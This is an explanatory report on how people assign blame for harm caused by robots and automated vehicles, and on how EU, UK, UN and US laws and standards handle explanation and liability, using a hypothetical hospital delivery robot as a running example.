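| Third participant, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The third gave the victim and the user much larger shares and reduced the deployer's. If a court reduced compensation for a $100,000 loss by the victim's share of fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first participant's answer and $75,000 under the third's.

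Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the analysed answers. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both. After allowing for proportional scaling, the figure was 26 out of 95 (27%). Those 26 answers were about 7% of all 389 valid answers, because most participants had not blamed the AI.

The higher figure assumes that the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault. But the researchers wrote two of the four cases so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, which gave participants some reason to put the blame elsewhere. The study also had no group that divided the fault twice without learning that the AI could not bear any, so some participants may have changed their answers for other reasons. Real jurors would also discuss the case with one another.

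Still, the results suggest that people who blame a company's machine will not necessarily go on to blame the company, and that victims have a financial reason to worry about whom people blame instead. For example, a juror who first blames the hospital robot might later decide that the visitor should have looked behind her.

### Does an explanation change who gets the blame?

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested whether an AI's explanations change whom people blame for its decisions. In their first experiment, 209 people read about an AI that rejected Taylor, a woman applying for a job as a software developer. The AI either gave no explanation, said that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it deserved.

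The explanation about experience had no significant effect on blame for the developer, the company or the AI. The discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI. Differences between the three versions accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and 1% for the AI.

In the second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital's AI that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. Again, the AI gave no reason, an ordinary reason or a discriminatory one. The woman either received medication after eight hours or died waiting. Blame for the developer depended most on whether the reason was discriminatory, while blame for the hospital depended most on whether she died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may blame each party for what it controls, since the developer shapes the AI's reasons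 and the hospital decides whether to use the AI.

These results suggest that what an explanation reveals matters more than whether the machine gives one. In the hospital corridor, "I stopped late because of an obstacle" might leave blame unchanged, whereas "My developers never tested me with people who step backwards" could lead people to blame the manufacturer. But the manufacturer has little reason to build a robot that gives the second explanation.

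The first experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small effect of ordinary explanations. Participants judged an AI making decisions about people rather than a robot moving among them. An earlier study that Lima and colleagues cite found that people blamed users less when a machine explained why it had made a mistake.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warned in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations could help designers escape blame, because a machine that gives reasons may look like an agent that deserves blame. The 2023 experiments count against this, since people did not blame the AI more when it explained its decisions.

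The 2022 article also warned that explanations could make it seem that the people affected by a machine have control over its decisions. Contrastive or counterfactual explanations could easily do this. "If you had not stepped back, I would have passed safely" and "If I had been moving at half the speed, I would have stopped in time" may both be true, but a robot that gives only the first makes the accident sound like the visitor's mistake.

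### Apologies, autonomy and social identity

An apology might also affect blame, but much of the research measures other effects, such as trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues, for instance, found that people often trusted a robot more if it acknowledged a failure, but did not ask whom people blamed. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) cite a study in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for mistakes to robots that blamed a person or the team. That preference could suit a manufacturer, because a robot that says "I'm sorry, that was my fault" places the blame on the only party that cannot pay compensation.

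None of the experiments above measures how much people blame a robot, its operator and its manufacturer across versions of an accident that differ only in whether the robot explains itself, apologises or states its limits. Such an experiment would show whether a robot's apology reduces the blame people place on its manufacturer.

In another study that Stedtler and Leventi cite, people blamed a robot almost as much as they blamed a human when it was presented as autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings when it was presented as non-autonomous. A manufacturer that advertises its robot's independence may therefore encourage people to blame the robot.

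In a philosophical article about social identity, Stedtler and Leventi argue that people's reactions to mistakes often reflect who holds power as well as who did wrong, and that robots can reinforce this. For example, many voice assistants have female voices and do work that people associate with women. If such assistants constantly apologise, people may come to expect women to apologise and make amends too, and may blame those who refuse. In one experiment they cite, men preferred apologetic assistants with female voices to apologetic ones with male voices, and interrupted assistants more often than women did. This fits their concern, but it does not show that the men then treated women differently. Stedtler and Leventi call for more research on that question.

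### Robots as witnesses

If the hospital robot can answer questions, investigators may be tempted to interview it as they would the porter or the nurse. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues examine the risks of this in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*. They point out that a robot cannot testify because it is not a legal person, but that a court might accept its account as evidence by treating it as another way of presenting the robot's stored data.

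Many people want machines that can help reconstruct accidents. In a survey that Salvini and colleagues cite, respondents considered a self-driving car that hits a girl called Molly when there are no witnesses, and 73% expected the law to ban driving software that could not recall such a collision.

But recalling data is different from giving testimony. A log might record an object at 0.45 metres and a command to stop. A robot that says "I saw her step back and tried to stop" adds a claim about what it recognised and intended. As the experiments on driving models showed, such a statement may have little connection to what caused the movement. Salvini and colleagues warn that judges who do not understand the technology may still accept the robot's statement, partly because they know that people lie and misremember but assume that machines are accurate.

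A lawyer can cross-examine the porter about where he was standing and whether he has a reason to protect the hospital. Testing the robot's account requires an expert and perhaps the manufacturer's help, as does reading its logs. Salvini and colleagues add that UK courts presume a computer was working properly unless someone challenges this, which usually means paying an expert.

A device's original purpose can also bias the evidence it records. Salvini and colleagues describe a car that monitors its driver for drowsiness. The manufacturer might set the alarm to sound at the first possible sign of drowsiness to reduce its own liability. That may be sensible for safety, but after a crash the record of an alarm could make an alert driver look negligent.

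A robot's appearance can also affect human witnesses. Investigators told Salvini and colleagues that people describe social robots as they would describe people or animals, for example as shy. A witness who says that the robot "got impatient" is interpreting its behaviour, so the investigator should ask how fast it moved, how close it came and what sound it made. A very human-like robot could leave witnesses unsure whether they saw a robot or a person. In one study, people who saw an android for about two seconds could not tell that it was a robot.

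Salvini and colleagues present these as possible problems but do not test how judges or jurors respond to a robot's account. They mainly recommend that investigators never rely on such an account alone and always be able to extract the raw data.

### Does a better display make the operator more to blame?

An interface that gives operators more information may also expose them to more blame. Matthias's argument supports this, because he holds that fair blame requires knowledge and control, and a good display can increase both.

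Elish compares her two cases with the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

| Accident | What the operators could see and do | Whom press coverage mainly blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose; only patients' reports of pain suggested otherwise | The computer |
| Three Mile Island | Alarms showed that something was wrong, but operators lacked the information or authority to correct it | The operators |
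| Flight 447 | The pilots had enough information to recover, but it came with confusing warnings | The pilots |

The Therac-25 technicians had the least information and largely escaped blame, which fits the argument. But the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. That delay may have protected the technicians from blame more than their lack of information did. The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed even though their instruments were misleading, so a poor display does not reliably protect an operator from blame. None of these cases or experiments isolates the effect of the display. Researchers could do so by describing the same accident with different screens and asking people to rate separately how much they blame the operator and the designer.

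Extra information makes it fairer to blame an operator only if they could have used it to prevent the harm. Suppose the hospital operator gets a clear alarm 20 seconds before Robot 4 reaches a fallen patient. The operator has practised for this, has no other urgent task and has a working stop button. If they keep watching a video instead, they deserve blame for ignoring the alarm.

Suppose six robots each send 50 warnings during an eight-hour shift, so the operator receives one every 96 seconds on average. Only one of the 300 requires action. The operator misses it, and a collision follows. The log will show that the screen displayed the warning, which makes the operator look careless, but the designer chose a system that buried it among 299 others. If the warning had appeared only two seconds before the collision, the operator would have known about the danger but had no time to prevent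 it.

Rules can shift fault in the same way. Elish explains that, under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot appears to be the only part of the system that malfunctioned, even if few people could have understood the situation in that time.

The same test applies when a manufacturer states its robot's limits. If the manual says that the robot may not detect people who step backwards, it is fair to hold the hospital responsible for sending the robot through a crowded lift lobby when a quieter route was available. But the warning should not shift fault to a visitor who never saw it, or excuse a manufacturer that could have corrected the problem at reasonable cost.

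Blaming the operator does not have to reduce the designer's fault. In Tempe, Uber had also contributed to the crash, although only the operator faced criminal charges. In Austin, the wording of the question may have contributed to the remote agent's wrong answer. Participants in Lima and colleagues' experiments rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone heavily. A jury that divides 100% of the fault must lower one party's share to raise another's. Before it shifts fault from the designer to the operator because a screen showed a warning, it should ask whether the designer could have made the machine stop without waiting for the operator.

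## What do laws and standards require?

In most places, unless the visitor with the broken wrist sues, the manufacturer does not have to tell her why its robot hit her. Some laws require manufacturers to explain a machine to a regulator before they sell it, others require them to keep records, and a few help an injured person win a case without an explanation. The table shows the position in December 2026.

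| Instrument | Who has to comply | From when | Does it cover the hospital robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Published in 2022 | If the manufacturer chooses |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturers seeking approval for self-driving vehicles in countries that apply it | About 30 January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Companies that supply or use certain AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only indirectly |
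| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of machines sold in the EU | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and importers | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies behind self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 | No |
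| US crash-reporting order | Companies that make or run certain automated vehicles | 2021 | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense | 2012, revised in 2023 | No |

### Scoring the hospital robot against IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is the final version of the transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft. The draft sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. An assessor checks whether the machine demonstrably has the feature each level requires.

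Suppose the hospital robot comes with a manual, has a "Why?" button, saves camera images from around the time of a collision, and logs its decisions and reasons in an open format. The table shows how it scores against the draft's levels for two audiences.

| Level | What users need | Robot | What accident investigators need | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Yes | A device that captures and plays back the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | Yes |
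| 2 | An interactive visual guide or simulation | No | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements | Yes |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | Yes | A log in an open or industry format that includes high-level decisions | Yes |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if...?" | No | The reasons for those decisions | Yes |
| 5 | Not defined | – | Tools for visualising the log | No |

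For users, the levels are independent of one another, and the robot meets levels 1 and 3. For investigators, each level includes all the lower ones, and the robot reaches level 4. This cumulative scale can produce odd results. If the hospital turned off camera recording to protect privacy, and the robot kept no other playable record of its surroundings, its score would fall from 4 to 0 even though it still logged every decision.

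A machine complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call a machine "compliant" without giving its score for each audience. They expect manufacturers to choose their target levels after assessing the risks. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, level 3 is enough for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That reasoning would not apply to a delivery robot that learns from its whole fleet.

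The levels measure whether a feature exists, not whether its output is faithful. The hospital robot reaches level 4 by logging "Bed moving away", whether or not that is why it kept moving. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of behaviour, so a strict assessor could object to a false reason. But the levels do not require tests like those in which researchers changed a model's stated reason to see whether its path changed.

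### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two parallel sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. One, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, is for a different group of countries, including the United States and China, and takes effect in each one only when that country puts it into national law.

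The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185 on driverless vehicles, which will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. China has published its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

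The manufacturer's main duty under the UN rules is to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car always waits for a school bus that is loading children. It would argue that the cameras recognise the bus's lights in all conditions and that the software never lets the car move off while they are flashing. It would support each part of the argument with simulations, track tests and road trials. The authorities assess this evidence and can ask for more tests. Independent auditors must also examine how the company manages safety.

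In a safety case, the manufacturer explains in advance why a vehicle should behave safely, so the case cannot cover dangers that nobody at the company has thought of. In-service reporting is supposed to catch these. The manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to correct the safety case.

Carmakers dispute which events should be reported. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US industry, supported the global regulation but objected to parts of the draft. It pointed out that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing because of minor damage to a sensor. These are fair criticisms, but higher thresholds would also exclude early signs of trouble. Even the draft's injury threshold would not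 have covered the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, because nobody was hurt.

One alternative is to monitor risky driving before it causes a crash. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A measure of the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

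The Alliance also objected to the requirement that a vehicle drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", because the draft does not say how to measure this. The UN group chose to rely more on safety cases and reporting than on pass-or-fail tests. That makes the rules adaptable to new technology, but two authorities could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

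### What the vehicle must show and record

The UN rules distinguish between systems that need a person to take over on request and those that do not. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft rules require a vehicle to show immediately whether an attempt to switch on automated driving has succeeded. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that needs a person must also check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

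One sign of readiness is that the person is looking at an area relevant to driving. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group have proposed stricter checks. The person's gaze could move between several such areas, but they would also have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the request. The car would also stop any film it was showing and hand over control gradually. The Tempe crash supports their case. The operator was looking at the road for about the last second before the crash, which might satisfy a gaze check, but she had not had time to understand what was happening.

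Another provision of the draft requires a vehicle to stay where it is after a collision unless someone such as a police officer directs it to move. The Alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States, but the Cruise car in San Francisco would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had followed this rule.

The rules also require the vehicle to have a recorder for automated driving, whose proposed contents appear above. Sidley reports that the data must be protected against manipulation and available in a standard format through an electronic interface. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret the data. These requirements would make it much easier for police to read a driverless car's data. They would not have helped police in Key Largo, because Autopilot requires a driver to supervise it and is therefore outside the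 rules.

### What the UN postponed

The first version of the rules left several subjects for later, including remote assistance, signals to people outside the vehicle, and connectivity, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN group also plans to revise the provisions on data recording, in-service reporting, and how the system hands back control.

The delay on remote assistance matters because an agent's wrong answer sent the Waymo car past the school bus. A British paper from October 2026 proposes that the group begin by agreeing on terms. It distinguishes four activities:

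- **Remote termination:** disabling the automated driving system.
- **Fleet management:** observing vehicles without driving them.
- **Remote assistance:** giving information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself.
- **Remote driving:** controlling the vehicle from a distance.

The paper suggests defining these terms first, without adding any requirements. Later rules could cover what a vehicle does when it expects help and none arrives. That would address the stalled cars in San Francisco, but the Austin case needs a different rule because the help that arrived was wrong.

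Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, noting in its paper that investigators may be unable to see how such a system made a decision, reproduce that decision or find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the problems before drafting any amendments, so the UN does not yet specifically require these systems to be explainable. The group's second phase runs until at least 2028. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

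### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

The EU's AI Act contains broad duties to explain, but most do not apply directly to robots or cars. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the supplier must build in automatic logging and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also provide the organisation using the system with instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The design should also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on machines, although experiments suggest that warnings alone do little to prevent over-reliance.

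These duties were due to apply from August 2026 in many cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as surgical robots. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design.

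The same amendment moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that already covered cars, where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as logging, instructions, oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that serves as a safety component, for example by detecting people in the robot's path, if the machinery needs an independent safety assessment. They probably will not cover software that only schedules deliveries. The amendment does not require the Commission to copy the AI Act's separate duties for organisations that use AI, such as assigning oversight to trained staff, so the hospital may face fewer duties than the manufacturer.

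The AI Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on AI systems in the listed high-risk uses. Suppose the visitor goes to the emergency department with her broken wrist, and an AI system helps staff decide to put her at the back of the queue. If this affects her significantly, she can ask the hospital what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act gives her no such right concerning the robot that broke her wrist. People may not be able to rely on the right before December 2027, because the amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, although it did not expressly postpone the right itself.

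The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes closer to requiring robots to explain their actions. It applies from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, a machine that learns and acts with some autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". The hospital robot might meet this requirement by displaying "Waiting: gap too narrow" at the ward door. The duty is to operators, so it does not entitle an injured visitor to an account of what happened.

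The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movements and alert them to danger, and the machine must not run without it. Manufacturers may struggle to meet this requirement because a dirty lens can make the display inaccurate even when it is complete.

Machines that learn must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. This record is only for showing national authorities, on request, that the machine meets the rules, so the visitor cannot demand it under this regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* adds that no harmonised AI standards are available yet for machinery, so manufacturers may temporarily rely on standards written for the AI Act.

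### Winning a claim without explaining the failure

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives the visitor more practical help. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if nobody was careless, and it expressly covers software. The national laws that implement it apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer supplied the hospital's robot before then, the 1985 rules still apply.

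Under both sets of rules, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This is difficult if she cannot explain what went wrong inside a neural network. The new directive lets a court presume some of these facts. Suppose the manufacturer supplied the robot in February 2027:

1. The visitor shows the court the corridor video and her medical records. They make her claim plausible, so the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant logs and test reports. It can limit the order to protect trade secrets.
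2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also require it to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.
3. If the manufacturer discloses everything but the logs do not reveal the cause, she can look for another route. The court will presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
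4. If neither applies, she can argue that the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove. She must still show that a defect is likely. An expert might run an identical robot past a dummy 20 times with a bed moving beside it and 20 times without. If the robot brakes too late in nine of the first 20 runs and none of the others, she has good evidence of a defect even though nobody knows how the network confused the dummy with the bed.
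5. The court can then presume the defect, its link to her injury, or both. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that she stepped back when the robot was less than 0.56 metres away, too close for it to stop. She could reply that it should have been moving more slowly near the lifts.

According to the directive's preamble, a claimant relying on step 4 does not have to explain the AI's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove. The manufacturer, however, may need a convincing explanation to rebut the presumption.

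She could still lose. The expert tests would cost money, and the manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. She generally has three years to sue, but the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to keep its decision data for only one year, so her lawyer should immediately ask the manufacturer to preserve it.

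The directive helps her less if the hospital was at fault, for example because staff never cleaned the lens. The Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A claim against the hospital would therefore depend on ordinary national law.

### Who answers when a car drives itself in Britain?

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers much of the responsibility for driving from the person in the car to a company. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. If the car breaks a speed limit while driving itself, the person in the driving seat does not commit the offence. The government may fine the company, order it to correct the software or withdraw its authorisation. The person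 remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car issues a proper request and gives them enough time.

A car qualifies only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The rule would not protect the drivers in Key Largo and Katy, because they were supposed to supervise their cars.

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the authorities false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers serious injury. Cruise's incomplete accounts of its San Francisco accident show why such an offence might be useful.

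The Act creates government inspectors to investigate accidents, who can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to answer questions. Their purpose is to identify and reduce risks, and does not include establishing blame or liability. As in aviation, this could help people speak openly, but an injured pedestrian cannot rely on the inspectors to decide who should pay.

The injured pedestrian may not need them to. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays for injuries the car causes while driving itself. She does not have to prove a defect or carelessness, although the insurer can pay less if she was partly at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

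Most of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations. In 2025, the government announced plans to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

### Reports, recalls and lawsuits in the United States

United States law imposes no general duty to explain what an automated vehicle did. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal standard yet covers automated driving as a whole. Authorities rely mainly on crash reports and recalls, and injured people rely on the courts.

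In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting its crash reports for another three years, using a streamlined version that focuses on safety-critical information. The reports are for the regulator, and an injured person has no right to the parts that a company keeps confidential.

Recall law sometimes forces a company to explain more. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and describe the defect and the events that led to its decision. This is why Waymo disclosed the software fault that made its cars drive past school buses. But such a report describes a fault across a fleet and need not explain a particular crash. A company that denies having a defect will not file a report unless NHTSA compels it to.

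A person who sues can demand logs and test records through the court's disclosure process, as the plaintiffs in Benavides did. The rules on proving a defect vary by state. Claimants often have to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer design, which usually takes expert evidence. Many state courts also let a jury infer a defect if defects usually cause that kind of accident and other causes are unlikely. The hospital visitor might therefore win in the United States without explaining the robot's software, although this inference works best for obvious malfunctions.

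The UN's global regulation will not automatically change this. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin a national process to adopt some or all of it, or to give written notice if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. Part of the reason, the Alliance explains, is that federal vehicle standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to test their own compliance, whereas a safety case calls for judgement.

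NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on remote assistance, human-machine interfaces and data recording. In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced a bill in February 2026 that would clarify NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

### Weapons

None of the civilian rules above gives the victim of an autonomous weapon a right to an explanation, and the EU's AI Act expressly excludes military systems. The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, binds the Department of Defense and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and know how to turn its functions on and off. Weapons must be tested realistically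 before use, and senior officials must also approve some of them first.

These duties address problems like those in the Patriot shootdowns, where crews saw a missile symbol but not the basis for that classification. But the directive exempts from the senior review some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks, and it does not define "appropriate". Since the directive is an internal policy, the department can change it or make exceptions.

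*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the British non-profit Article 36, proposes a stronger rule. It uses "explicability" to mean that people can understand a technology's inner workings well enough to hold someone accountable for its use. A legal requirement of explicability would prohibit weapons that work in certain opaque ways. Governments could also check for explicability when they review new weapons, and the requirement would help courts judge how soldiers used the weapons that remained legal.

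A military might object that an opaque system could distinguish soldiers from civilians more accurately than one that people can understand. If tests in realistic conditions proved this, banning the opaque system could lead to more deaths. But an enemy may deliberately create conditions the tests did not include, and a commander who does not understand the system will find it harder to predict its response. The experiments on driving models also suggest that a government should not accept a weapon's written reasons as proof that it is explicable.

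Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The current group of experts had the much narrower task of agreeing on elements of a possible international instrument and reporting to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. That task left open whether the instrument would be binding, and because the group had to agree by consensus, a single country could block the result. Even if the group agreed, countries would still have to negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty before it bound anyone.

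### What a court needs explained

In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger ask what courts need to know when someone sues over an autonomous system. A court first needs an account of what happened and why, in terms that people without technical training can understand. It may also need what they call second-order explanations, which concern what the manufacturer told users and certifiers before the accident.

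The relevant facts depend on whom the victim sues. If the victim sues the hospital robot's manufacturer, the court might ask whether a sensor failed, whether engineers trained the software for crowded lift lobbies and how often other robots in the fleet make the same mistake. In a claim against the hospital, it would ask when staff could reasonably rely on the robot, what the screen showed them and whether they could have overridden it. The court could not answer any of these questions from an explanation that the robot "detected an obstacle late".

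Buiten and colleagues argue that a manufacturer should not escape liability by saying that nobody knows why its AI acted as it did, and should have to explain how it dealt with that unpredictability. They also suggest that courts could treat a lack of explainability as evidence of a defect if the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a more explainable design. That would give manufacturers a reason to choose such designs, but it could also reward those whose robots give fluent but unfaithful explanations. A court would need evidence that the explanations were faithful before giving a manufacturer credit for them.

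### A duty to explain or a duty to pay?

Some lawyers would avoid much of this difficulty through strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm regardless of fault. Several countries already apply it to the owners or keepers of motor vehicles. Under its simplest form, the visitor would only have to show that the robot caused her injury. Product liability is strict in a narrower sense, because she must still prove a defect, which brings back disputes about how the machine works.

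Strict liability can also encourage safety. Suppose a company's robots injure 100 people a year, each with losses of $60,000, and a better sensor costing $2 million a year would prevent half of the injuries. If only one victim in ten can prove a defect, the company pays $600,000 a year, and the sensor would save it only $300,000. If strict liability makes it pay every victim, the sensor saves it $3 million and is worth buying. The company then has a financial reason to find out why its robots hit people, even if no law requires it to disclose what it finds.

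The main weakness of strict liability is that the company can keep what it learns to itself. Another manufacturer might use the same sensor without knowing about the fault, and a regulator might not know which robots to stop. The visitor can also be compensated without learning whether someone ignored a failed test. And a company that can afford the claims may decide that paying them is cheaper than preventing the injuries. If the sensor in the example cost $4 million a year, strict liability alone would not make the company buy it.

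Strict liability does not remove every dispute about causes. If a visitor fell while stepping away from a robot that never touched her, the court would still have to decide whether the robot caused the fall. Explanations would also matter if the manufacturer blamed her for stepping backwards.

A duty to explain can spread lessons and expose misconduct, but it does not by itself cover an injured person's medical bills. Its value also depends on whether the explanation is faithful and whether someone has the skill to check it. A person with a modest injury may benefit much more from a prompt payment than from a log she cannot read.

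Britain's arrangement for self-driving cars separates compensating the victim from explaining the crash. The insurer pays an injured pedestrian first and can then claim against the manufacturer, so the dispute about the software is between two companies that can afford experts. The pedestrian gets her money without having to explain the failure, but she may never learn why the car hit her unless an inspector investigates and publishes the findings.
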